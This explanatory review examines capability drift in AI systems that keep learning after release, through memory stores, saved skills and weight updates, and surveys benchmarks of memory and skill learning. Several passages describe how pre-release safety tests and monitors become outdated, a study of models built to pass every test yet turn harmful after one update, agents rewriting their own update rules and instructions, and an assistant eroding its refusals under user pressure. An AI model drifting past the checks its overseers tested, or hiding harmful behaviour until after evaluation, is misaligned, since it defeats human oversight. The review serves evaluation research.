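# Capability drift in deployed AI systems that learn through memory and continual training

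## How a released AI system can keep learning

Most AI assistants run on a large language model, a program that a developer trains on a great deal of text and that writes answers to users' messages. Developers usually train the model, freeze it, test it and then release it. Using the model after release does not change it, so the results of a test made before release can still apply to the product months later. Developers, government testing institutes and regulators all rely on this.

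A growing number of AI systems keep learning after release. Some keep notes about their users or save procedures that worked. Others adjust the model itself in response to what happened in use. A *learning deployment* is a released system whose later behaviour depends on changes it keeps from its own use. A *snapshot* is the system at one moment, including everything it had learned by then. Users interact with later versions of the system than the snapshot that testers examined. *Capability drift* is the gain or loss in what the system can do that is caused by learning after the assessment.

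### The parts of a coding assistant

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), University of Oxford researcher Fazl Barez describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. A developer trains CodeBot on code repositories, and evaluators then test it. It refuses to write malware and explains why, gives limited help with known software vulnerabilities, with warnings, and writes code that follows a standard set of security guidelines. CodeBot passes, and programmers start to accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Ordinarily, CodeBot would stay the same until the developer trained a second version, but Barez also considers a case in which each of those reactions changes it, so that by month six it differs from the assistant the evaluators tested.

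Such changes can occur in different parts of the assistant. Its central part is the model, which consists mainly of *weights*, numbers that are set during training and determine the model's outputs. The model works on the text in its *context window*, the stretch of text it can take in at once, which can include the programmer's request, the files it has opened and the conversation so far. The *scaffold*, which some papers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. CodeBot's scaffold would open files, run the tests and return the results to the model.

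Two more parts carry things from one session to the next. A *memory store* is text or data that the system writes during use and reads again later. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant Claude Code, each session begins with an empty context window, and the software then loads notes that the assistant wrote in earlier sessions. For example, if a programmer says that the tests need a local database running, the assistant writes that down. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar store for the company's assistant Codex. The store holds project conventions and known pitfalls, and it stays off until the user turns it on.

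A *skill* is a saved procedure that an agent (a system that can act through tools as well as answer) loads for a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and reads the rest when a task seems to need it. The skill for PDF files, for example, includes a script that extracts the fields of a form. A skill written by a person is an ordinary software update. Anthropic also said it aimed to have agents write skills themselves after finishing a job, which would be a form of learning in use.

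### Four levels and one equation

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), classify systems by where they store what they learn. A frozen CodeBot carries nothing over from one request to the next. If it learns within a session, it follows a convention that the programmer explained that morning, but loses it when the session closes. If it learns through stored text, it writes the convention to its memory store and can read it there the next week. If it learns through changed parameters, its weights change, and it follows the convention without having to read it. One system can combine several of these kinds of learning.

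A single equation covers all four. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark that measures how much agents improve over a series of work assignments, write it as:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and s for the state that the system keeps outside the weights, such as notes and skills. The experience e is what the system can learn from at step n, such as records of its actions, error messages, and a user's corrections. U is the *update rule*, the procedure that turns experience into a changed system. The index n counts updates, so one step may cover a single correction or a month of work. If the weights stay fixed, the equation becomes U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), and all the learning happens in s.

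| Level | Weights θ | Stored state s | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | fixed | fixed | nothing changes |
| Within a session | fixed | fixed; only the context window fills up | until the session ends |
| Stored text | fixed | changes | until someone edits or deletes it |
| Changed parameters | change | may change too | until more training, or a return to an old copy |

Researchers disagree about how to classify an agent's changes to its own scaffold. Zhao and colleagues put prompts, tools and control code in s, along with the notes, while Pacchiardi and colleagues count a change in the agent's architecture as a change of parameters. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, avoid the choice by listing the model, its context, its tools and the architecture as separate things that can change. Rewritten code is hard to classify because an engineer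 can read and remove it, as with a note, but it governs how the system handles every task, as the weights do.

An agent can also change how it learns, which is why the update rule U has a subscript. If the agent revises its procedure for deciding what to remember, the next update follows a different rule from the last. Zhao and colleagues call retained changes of this sort recursive self-improvement. An evaluator who understood the update rule at release could not assume that it still applied later.

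### Learning in use and new versions

An AI system that doesn't learn in use can still change through new releases. A developer gathers feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it, and the new test results replace the old ones. Barez distinguishes this from learning in use because training and deployment never overlap. Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude new releases, along with one-off training that a user orders on their own data, because neither is automatic and continuous.

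Gao and colleagues set three stricter conditions: the system's own experience must drive the change, the change must have a lasting effect on behaviour, and the system must be able to start its own learning. What CodeBot picks up within a session hardly meets the second condition. Barez is narrower still and reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights, so he considers an assistant with a memory store to be a frozen model that retrieves stored information.

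The distinction between releasing a new version and learning during deployment is less clear when new versions come often. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on signals from live users and reports producing a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every five hours. Each checkpoint is a new version because the company runs the training. But what the model learns comes from use and stays in the product, and five hours leaves little time for the testing that precedes a major release. Composer is therefore best treated as a learning deployment whose developer controls the update rule. As of early 2026, according to the law and security publication Lawfare, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Learning through stored text, by contrast, is already a common product feature.

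### What a test before release can still support

Testing before release relies on an assumption that Pacchiardi and colleagues call temporal and user invariance. Because language models answer with some randomness, the assumption is that the same input produces the same distribution of answers, no matter who sends it or when. This holds for a frozen CodeBot. Evaluators can test only a small fraction of possible requests, and a clean result is no guarantee about the rest, but what they find for one request holds for every user until the next version.

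Because a system can learn within a session, an evaluator who asks for malware in the first message finds out little about how the system would respond to the same request after two hours of conversation. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to existing models that lose accuracy, and some of their safeguards, over long exchanges. When the session closes, however, the system returns to the snapshot that was tested. Evaluators can therefore check for these changes by holding long conversations of their own, which need to be no longer than the context window allows.

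A system that learns through stored text keeps the weights that evaluators examined, but its stored state changes, so a new session no longer starts from the system they tested. A test with an empty memory store describes CodeBot on a customer's first day. A year later, two programmers who open with the same message may get different behaviour from the same weights. Evaluators could try to fill the store themselves, and the forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses a doubt that the researcher Alex Mallen raised about this. An artificial store of the right size may be feasible, but it would lack the chains of cause and effect that months of real work produce, and building those up before release is probably impractical. Emptying the store does restore the tested snapshot.

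When training changes a system's weights, evaluators' tests of the old weights no longer establish how the system will behave. Starting a new session or emptying the memory store doesn't undo the change; that requires a saved copy of the old weights. Barez notes that someone can delete a harmful document that an assistant retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Good behaviour before an update also doesn't guarantee good behaviour after it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that a model can pass every test of its visible answers and still turn harmful after a single innocuous update, and it demonstrates this with language models built to do so. Because these models were built for the purpose, they don't show how often this would happen by accident.

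Filters and monitors that run after release can become outdated as the system learns, because developers tune them on the version they tested. For example, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may raise alarms over requests that the system has since learned to handle well, or miss a kind of failure that did not exist at release.

### Capability, propensity and forgetting

Evaluators test both CodeBot's *capability*, such as whether it can find an exploitable flaw in a program when it tries, and its *propensity*, such as whether it tends to agree to find one for a stranger. Each of Barez's thought experiments changes only one of these. In the first, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them without anyone having intended it. In the second, users object when CodeBot refuses ("I'm a security professional"),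 and most of them are telling the truth. Because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it gradually refuses less, though it is no better at exploiting vulnerabilities than before. A single score for harmful help would combine the two changes, even though the first requires reassessing what CodeBot could do if misused and the second requires fixing its refusals.

Some changes fit neither category. Pacchiardi and colleagues separately classify particular facts, such as a memorised access key, and the tools and permissions a system holds. A CodeBot that has saved the password to a customer's database can do more damage than before, but no test of programming skill would detect the change.

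Narrow lessons can also have broad effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began mentioning goblins more often after trainers rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. That side effect was harmless and arose in a developer's training run. When a system learns in use, such side effects have many more chances to occur, and fewer people are watching for them.

Drift can also reduce a system's capabilities. In *catastrophic forgetting*, later learning causes a substantial loss of earlier capabilities. Researchers described the problem in 1989. A neural network stores all the tasks it learns in the same weights, so learning a second task can overwrite what it learned from the first. For example, a CodeBot that retrains itself on one firm's in-house programming language might get worse at Python. The problem remains hard to solve, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some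 evidence that larger language models may forget more.

CodeBot might also get worse at refusing. Its training to refuse requests for malware is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and Barez stresses that nothing isolates it from the rest. A change that an engineer would log as forgetting can therefore result in more harmful answers to the public.

Stored text can make an AI system perform worse, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the text that caused the problem reverses the loss. For example, Anthropic warns Claude Code users that the assistant follows long instruction files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

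### Bounded, readable, shared

One change can be much harder to assess than another at the same level. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes agents along three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

Updates are *unbounded* if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the snapshot that evaluators tested. Claude Code has a weak bound. At the start of a session, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes, whichever limit comes first, but it can open more files at any time. Limiting the size of the notes also does little to limit behaviour, because an instruction to skip all security checks takes up only one line.

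*Readable* changes are ones a person can inspect. Claude Code's notes are plain text files that the user can open, correct or delete, while a change in weights alters a vast number of numerical values. The level at which a change occurs does not fully determine whether it is readable, since a memory store can hold a model's internal activations instead of words, and researchers may learn to interpret some weight changes. Anthropic says that Claude takes the notes into account as context but is not guaranteed to follow them, so an auditor who has read every note must still test how the assistant behaves.

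Systems also differ in who receives the change. The notes Claude Code writes stay on one machine, a team can share an instruction file, and Cursor's retrained weights serve Composer's users in general. With private learning, each user's copy follows its own *trajectory*, the path of its capabilities and propensities as experience accumulates. No evaluator can follow every trajectory, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want to test samples of them in advance. Shared learning leaves only one system to examine, but a bad lesson from one user then reaches everyone.

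Barez's CodeBot, whose weights change month after month in response to the reactions of thousands of programmers, is at the difficult end of all three. The forum post says companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents whose updates are both unbounded and opaque. It expects open-source versions once the technique is widespread, and says that if those turn out to be much more capable than bounded agents, companies would have a reason to offer them too.

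## Experiments on accumulated memory

An assistant that keeps notes can change a great deal even if its weights stay fixed. After a month on one customer's database, CodeBot might need only one query to answer a question that used to take five. It might also rely on a note about a table that the customer has since renamed. Researchers study both effects by giving an agent a long series of related tasks, letting it keep what it learns, and comparing it with a copy that starts every task without memory of earlier ones. Both use the same model, so any difference beyond chance comes from the stored experience.

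### Measuring a learning gain

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) calculates *learning gain*, which is a system's performance with accumulated experience minus the same system's performance without it. A high or rising score alone does not prove that an agent learned, because a strong model may not need any experience and later tasks may simply be easier. The benchmark calculates the gain separately for every task, so a task's difficulty affects both runs and cancels out.

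Their tasks use different scales, from poker winnings to forecasting errors. To compare them, they divide the average gain by the room the system had left to improve:

normalised gain = (with experience − without experience) / (maximum − without experience)

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. An agent that rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalised gain of 25%, though its score rises by only a third as much. If experience makes an agent worse, its normalised gain is negative.

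A weak agent can learn a lot and still do worse than a strong one that learned nothing, so Asawa and colleagues report both the gain and the score with experience. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends the same matched comparison, on the grounds that many existing tests check only whether an agent can recall stored information, not whether that information improves its actions.

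### How much current agents gain

Continual Learning Bench has 301 tasks in six series. Each series contains a pattern that no model could know from training but that an agent could discover while doing the tasks. Two or three specialists in the relevant field reviewed each series. The table gives the best system's normalised gain, calculated from the paper's totals.

| Series | What the agent can learn | Gain of the best system |
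|---|---|---|
| 90 scans of a radio band | which channels exist, including those now silent | 24% |
| 19 bugs in two Python projects | where the relevant code and tests are | 23% |
| 20 rounds of patient data on a fictional disease | which traits predict survival across five studies | 7% |
| 40 questions about an unfamiliar database | what the tables contain, and in which units | 25% |
| 120 hands of poker | the fixed habits of each opponent | 3% |
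| 12 yearly forecasts of furniture sales | growth rates by product and city | 71% |

On average, the best system captured 25.4% of the improvement available to it. The gains in poker and in the disease series are too small to distinguish from chance. The 71% result in sales forecasting partly reflects the set-up, in which each year's task includes only one store's figures for the past year. An agent that saves the earlier files has more data to work with, whatever else it has learned.

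In the database series, for example, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of those 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that learns these quirks early can answer later questions in a query or two. After question 20, one table is renamed, a date column is split in two, and a new price column is added beside the old one, which still holds outdated prices. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier can then run a query that produces no error but returns the wrong number.

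Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, learned the most in this series. Its average score per question was 0.21 when it started fresh and 0.55 when it kept its experience, so a test with an empty memory would have greatly underestimated its ability.

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a method for retaining experience. The best overall was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest method, *full context*, which keeps the whole record of earlier tasks in the context window without selecting or summarising any of it. Some of the other agents kept a notepad that the model rewrote as it worked. Others used Mem0, a memory system that automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant, or Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which maintains a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after every task.

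| Way of keeping experience | Gain with GPT-5.4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Coding assistant that condenses long conversations (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | not tested |
| ACE | 8.6% | not tested |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% |

The paper's conclusion that plain full context outperforms dedicated memory systems holds for ACE and for the notepad with these two models, but it is too strong as a general rule. Mem0 matched full context on gain, though its overall score was lower, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did slightly better than full context. The uncertainty is also large, about nine points either way for GPT-5.4 with full context. The results do show that spending more on elaborate memory did not improve performance. ACE cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for full context with the same model.

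Full context works only until the context window fills up. The longest series had 120 short tasks. An assistant deployed for a year would have to discard or condense some of its history.

Stored experience can also make performance worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over the 120 poker hands when it played each hand without notes, but only 115 when it used its notepad. In sales forecasting, one agent concluded from a single year's feedback that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and flattened its forecast. The next year it decided that it had underestimated them, and its forecast for 2039 jumped from 228 beds to 499 after that one round of feedback.

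In other cases the agent had the right information and didn't use it. By the fifteenth round of the disease series, one agent had seen several earlier studies that covered traits missing from the current data. It decided that the patient groups with those traits belonged to another study, and gave all 28 groups the same survival figures. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes four points at which memory can fail: the system may not keep the information, may not find it again, may not use it, or may use it without any benefit. This agent failed at the third point, which a test of recall alone might have missed.

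Asawa and colleagues split the gain into the part from the first task after conditions change, when the agent has only its older experience to rely on, and the part from the tasks that follow, when it has some feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with full context and ACE gained almost nothing on the first task after a change, so most of what they had learned helped only while conditions stayed the same.

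### Newer models

These results are for models from the first half of 2026. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, keeps a *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard that still lists the same twelve systems, none newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, although its leaderboards for other tests already include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its figures for the twelve systems differ slightly from the paper's, so the order near the top is evidently not settled. Claude Code draws level with the best full-context system at 24.1%, and Mem0 with GPT-5.4 moves ahead of full context with the same model, at 22.4% to 18.9%.

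A more capable model may not learn more from experience. Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two Claude models, gained 19.5% with full context, less than Sonnet 4.6 gained.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer models on longer pieces of work. It has 120 jobs drawn from 89 professional roles, and each job has five assignments that build on one another. In one job, the agent reviews which bug fixes an old processor design needs, tests one of them, adapts it to the old design, gets the result through a security review and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, which means meeting every requirement on a checklist that averages 27 items. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 28 of the 120 jobs.

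The paper also reports a median gain of 5.3 percentage points, across 17 systems, between two complete runs. In the first run, the agent could submit its work once per level and received no diagnostic feedback. In the second, an agent that failed was told which part of the checklist it had failed on and could try once more. The agents kept their memory in both runs. The gain does not show that the agents learned, because a second attempt with a hint would raise the score even of an agent with no memory, and passing a level on the second attempt also gives the agent access to later levels.

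The exam includes no run with memory removed. The paper notes that measuring the value of knowledge kept from one job to the next would require a separate comparison, in which the agent returns to its initial state before each job. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 47.7% or the 5.3 points came from what the model could already do and how much came from what it learned. We also can't tell why agents that had passed the first level passed the second 55% of the time, while those that had passed the fourth passed the fifth 80% of the time. Experience may have helped, but the higher rate could also reflect selection, because only the strongest attempts got that far.

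Scaffolds made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 27.3% of levels in the Hermes-Agent scaffold and 10.0% in OpenClaw. Scaffolds differ in much more than memory, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory either.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Full records take up a lot of room, so many memory systems have a language model condense them into general lessons and revise those lessons as new experience comes in. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this process can ruin a good memory.

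Their clearest experiment used 19 ARC-AGI-type puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then had it go through the same puzzles repeatedly, seeing the correct solution and updating its written lessons after each one. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of them. (The abstract says it failed 54%, but the experiment's own figures show it failed less than half.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the damage must have come from the repeated updating.

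A larger version of the experiment, with 33 puzzles, makes it unlikely that this was bad luck. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle at least once in ten attempts. After ten rounds of updates, there were only 20 puzzles it could solve even once in ten attempts.

The model merged unrelated lessons and stated rules too broadly, then confidently followed those rules. This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the puzzles never changed, so the model had no new kind of task to learn.

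The decline often follows an improvement. In a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded 20% of the time without memory, 64% with lessons from 8 examples, and 20% again with lessons from 128. Zhang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they let newer models inspect, revise or delete anything in their own memory. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
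|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four agents fell by at least ten points from their best scores, and only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher than when it started. GPT-5.5, by far the strongest without memory, gained almost nothing from it and ended ten points worse off. An evaluator who tested any of these agents at its peak would have overestimated how well it performed a few hundred tasks later.

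To find the step that caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order but restricted how it could update its memory.

| What the model may do when it updates | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
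| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Three problems build on each other. The model loses detail when it first condenses a record, which is why even the best way of writing lessons falls short of the raw records. Its existing lessons then influence how it interprets the next record. Finally, repeated editing gradually removes what made a lesson useful. The paper calls this editing the most damaging single step, but early mistakes that shape later lessons look at least as harmful. Banning edits recovered only 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well recovered another 20.

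A bad lesson can be specific. In the online shop, one stored procedure encouraged the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and the success rate rose when the researchers deleted it. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, lessons about putting an object somewhere lost the conditions under which they applied, so they misled the agent on chores where it had to clean the object first.

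Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep raw examples, delete them or condense them into lessons. The agents mostly kept the examples, and they reached about twice the accuracy of agents that had to condense everything. Agents that couldn't condense at all did just as well. Zhang and colleagues don't think raw records are a permanent answer, because the records grow without limit and are hard to apply to a new kind of problem. The researchers recommend keeping the records as evidence and condensing only occasionally.

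### Testing every step of the way

A single test at the end of a series of updates can't show when an ability appeared or whether later learning damaged it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests a frozen copy of the agent's stored material before any learning and after each of five updates. The tasks are simulated trading sessions, partly based on real market data, and the agent never learns from the test sessions.

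Lin and colleagues compared each learning agent with one that stores nothing, and also with the same learning agent when its stored material was switched off. The second comparison tests whether a gain depends on what the agent stored. An agent called SkillOpt beat the agent without memory by 0.76 on the benchmark's trading score in familiar kinds of session. That gain apparently did not depend on its stored material, since switching the material off made almost no difference across the test sessions.

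Only one of the three methods that store memories, the one that summarised each session, improved on the baseline both in familiar conditions and when the researchers changed how the market information looked or who the other traders were. Both improvements were small, at about 0.17. A method that drew a rule from a single session did worse than no memory. Keeping the recent history without summarising it gained 0.54 in familiar conditions and nothing in changed ones. SkillBoost, a method that writes reusable skills, had the largest gains, at 1.60 in familiar conditions and 0.54 in changed ones. Several of the same researchers introduced SkillBoost in an earlier paper.

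In the test for forgetting, agents practised one kind of session for two updates, learned three unrelated kinds, and then repeated the original test. The agent that stored nothing did worse the second time in 23.6% of cases, which can only be chance. SkillOpt got worse slightly less often, but when it did, its average loss was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the agent without memory. A good average can therefore hide a few users whose assistant has become much worse.

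The researchers also reversed a market pattern after three sessions, much as Continual Learning Bench changed its database halfway through. No method adapted reliably enough for the result to be statistically significant.

Part of the problem is deciding which changes to keep. Some of the agents had an *update gate*, a test that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps it. The gate's measurements agreed with performance on unseen sessions only about 56% of the time. A stricter gate cut the share of harmful updates that got through from 12.4% to 6.2%, but mostly by accepting fewer updates, and it rejected a better version in 16.5% of cases.

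This benchmark covers only five updates. In one of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, performance peaked at around step 20 and then declined up to step 100, so a similar decline could easily begin after the benchmark's last measurement.

### Why some memory methods do well

Other experiments found much more benefit from condensed lessons. Three well-known methods are ACE; ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies drawn from successes and failures; and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a running sheet of useful lessons for later problems. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE and ReasoningBank with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 78.4% without memory to 85.1% with ReasoningBank and 97.8% with ACE. On simulated science experiments, ACE raised the score from 66.9% to 91.9%, while ReasoningBank left it unchanged. Zeng and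 colleagues were promoting a rival method, Hippocam, so they had little reason to exaggerate ACE's results.

How can ACE do so well here and so poorly in Continual Learning Bench? Much of the answer is the baseline. Zeng and colleagues compared ACE with an agent that had no experience to draw on. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with an agent that had the raw records, and on ALFWorld with the model GPT-5.4-mini they got these success rates:

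| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 58% |
| ACE | 79% |
| All raw records | 90% |

ACE does much better than no memory but worse than the raw records from which it drew its lessons, so whether it looks like a success depends on which rows of the table are compared. Zhang and colleagues made 28 comparisons between a condensing method and the raw records, across seven combinations of model and test environment, and some version of the raw records won 26 of them. That count slightly favors the records, because the researchers tried six ways of selecting them and counted a win if any one of the six did better.

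Repetition also matters. ALFWorld has only six types of chore, so a general lesson about one of them will be useful repeatedly. The radio series in Continual Learning Bench needs exact frequencies, which a playbook of general advice is unlikely to preserve. On that series, ACE gained 0.02 points over 90 scans, while full context with the same model gained 26.4. On the bug-fixing series, where advice about navigating a project carries over, ACE had the highest score of all twelve systems. Zeng and colleagues found a similar contrast, with both ACE and ReasoningBank scoring zero on a memory test that required combining several stored facts.

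The quality of feedback is a weaker explanation. It fits the disease series, in which agents never learned how well they had done and hardly improved. But when Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with the correct solutions available, this helped in only four of the seven combinations. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, the success rate was 60% with the solutions and 74% without them. In the puzzle experiment, GPT-5.4's memory decayed even though it saw the correct solution at every step.

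Hippocam suggests one way to reconcile the two sets of results. It condenses old experience into increasingly general summaries but keeps the original messages, so the agent can go back to them when a summary isn't enough. It matched ACE on ALFWorld and scored 71.7% on the memory test where ACE scored zero. In a series of medical diagnoses, its accuracy was still rising between the 150th case and the 300th. ACE still did better on the science experiments, scoring 91.9% to Hippocam's 81.9%.

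## Experiments on agents that write their own skills and software

Some agents save skills as well as notes, and some rewrite their own scaffold. Both change what a system can do without changing its weights. A CodeBot that works out how to deploy a customer's website could save the steps as a script. It could also rewrite the tool it uses to edit files, which would affect nearly every task it does.

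An early example was Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager used GPT-4 to write short programs, such as one for crafting a tool. When a program worked, Voyager saved it in a library and could call it later as one step of a harder task.

### Skills from experts and skills from agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river data or finding attacks in network traffic. People with relevant experience wrote the skills, and reviewers rejected any skill that gave away the answer to a specific task. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

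For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills. In one session, the agent studied the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills to help. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|
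| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

In the revised version of SkillsBench, expert skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points, with a drop in all three combinations. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes results from the first version, released in February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29.9% without skills, 32.0% with self-written skills and 43.6% with expert skills. It adds that self-written skills sometimes did worse than no skills in that version too. In both versions, self-written skills fell far short of expert skills.

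This experiment tests whether a model can do better at a task by first writing down what it already knows. It provides little evidence about learning from use, because the agent wrote its skills before anyone had attempted the task and so had no failures to learn from.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drop by reading the records of twelve attempts, chosen because their results differed sharply between conditions. In ten of them, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. An unopened skill should not change the score, so this can't explain why Codex and Gemini CLI lost more than 11 points. Missing runs could account for at most about one point with Codex and three with Gemini CLI. With Claude Code, both sessions shared a workspace, and on one task the agent used up the attempt writing skills before it had produced an answer.

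Some self-written skills were simply wrong. For a task about a 3D scan, the agent's skill insisted that the measurements were in millimetres, and the mass it calculated came out a thousand times off. The expert skill for the same task warned against exactly that assumption. (Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so this failure is less clear-cut than it looks.)

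Even expert skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because they led the agent to use an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. Scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks that came with two or three skills, but by only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Those are different tasks, so the number of skills may not explain the gap. The result is still relevant to agents that save a skill after every job, because they will soon have far more than four.

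### What practice adds

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that automatically generated skills did better than expert skills. Codex with GPT-6 Luna attempted 83 of the SkillsBench tasks five times each.

| Skills | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| The agent's own, written without practice | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Experts' | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

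The newer model doesn't explain the improvement, since GPT-6 Luna also did slightly worse with skills it wrote without practice. The difference was that the agent could now practise on a version of each task with the same structure but different data and file names. An optimising agent gave a draft skill to a second agent, watched it attempt the practice version, worked out what had gone wrong and revised the skill, producing up to four candidates. A separate reviewer rejected candidates that the second agent never loaded. The optimising agent could also rewrite the short description that agents see before deciding whether to open a skill. This addresses the problem of ignored skills in SkillsBench.

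The optimising agent could read the practice task's tests and reference solution, which a deployed assistant could rarely do. The agent without skills got no practice at all. The 15-point gain therefore shows how much an agent can improve at a job after practising a close variant and checking its work against a correct answer. Those conditions are plausible for a firm that processes the same kind of invoice every week, but not for most of what people ask an assistant to do.

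The method's lead over the experts' skills is also less certain than its lead over no skills. It amounts to 18 of 415 attempts, and 13 of those came from five maths tasks. The experts' skills were better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. But the method also beat them by 5.3 points with another model and by 3.6 points in another scaffold. Optimised skills seem able to match expert ones on tasks like these, and may be somewhat better.

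The most important result for an evaluator is on 19 tasks that the agent failed on all five attempts, both without skills and with skills written by experts. With optimised skills, it passed 30.5% of its attempts at these tasks. Testers would have concluded before release that the system could not do them, even if they had given it the experts' skills.

Skill∞'s optimising agent can also revise its own instructions, which are themselves a skill. The original instructions let it select a new draft that scored no better than the old one if the draft addressed a known failure. After some practice, the agent changed this to require evidence from an actual run that the failure had become less severe. It then selected 54% of tied drafts, down from 83%. With the original instructions, Skill∞ passed 55.9% of attempts, so the revision accounts for nearly five points of its final score.

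### Whether a skill works on the next task

A skill that helps with the tasks an agent practised on may not help with others of the same kind. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* They compared six ways of producing skills on six benchmarks, using the same model and tasks for every method. Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved the agent's score on the practice tasks. On new tasks, 5 of those 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent did worse on new tasks than it did with no skill.

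The weak skills often presented a fix for one task as a rule for every task. One skill included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one, which a later edit changed to always creating one. The edit raised the score on practice tasks by 5 points and lowered it on new tasks by 5. GPT-5.4's written lessons had a similar flaw in the puzzle experiment.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which a skill made an agent fail a task it could already do. The agent practised on a medical intake form and learned to leave a field empty if the instructions did not mention it. It was tested on a court form with boxes that the applicant has to mark "no" by default. Without the skill, the agent passed all four attempts. With the skill, it failed all five. A second round of practice didn't help, because nothing on the medical form revealed the problem.

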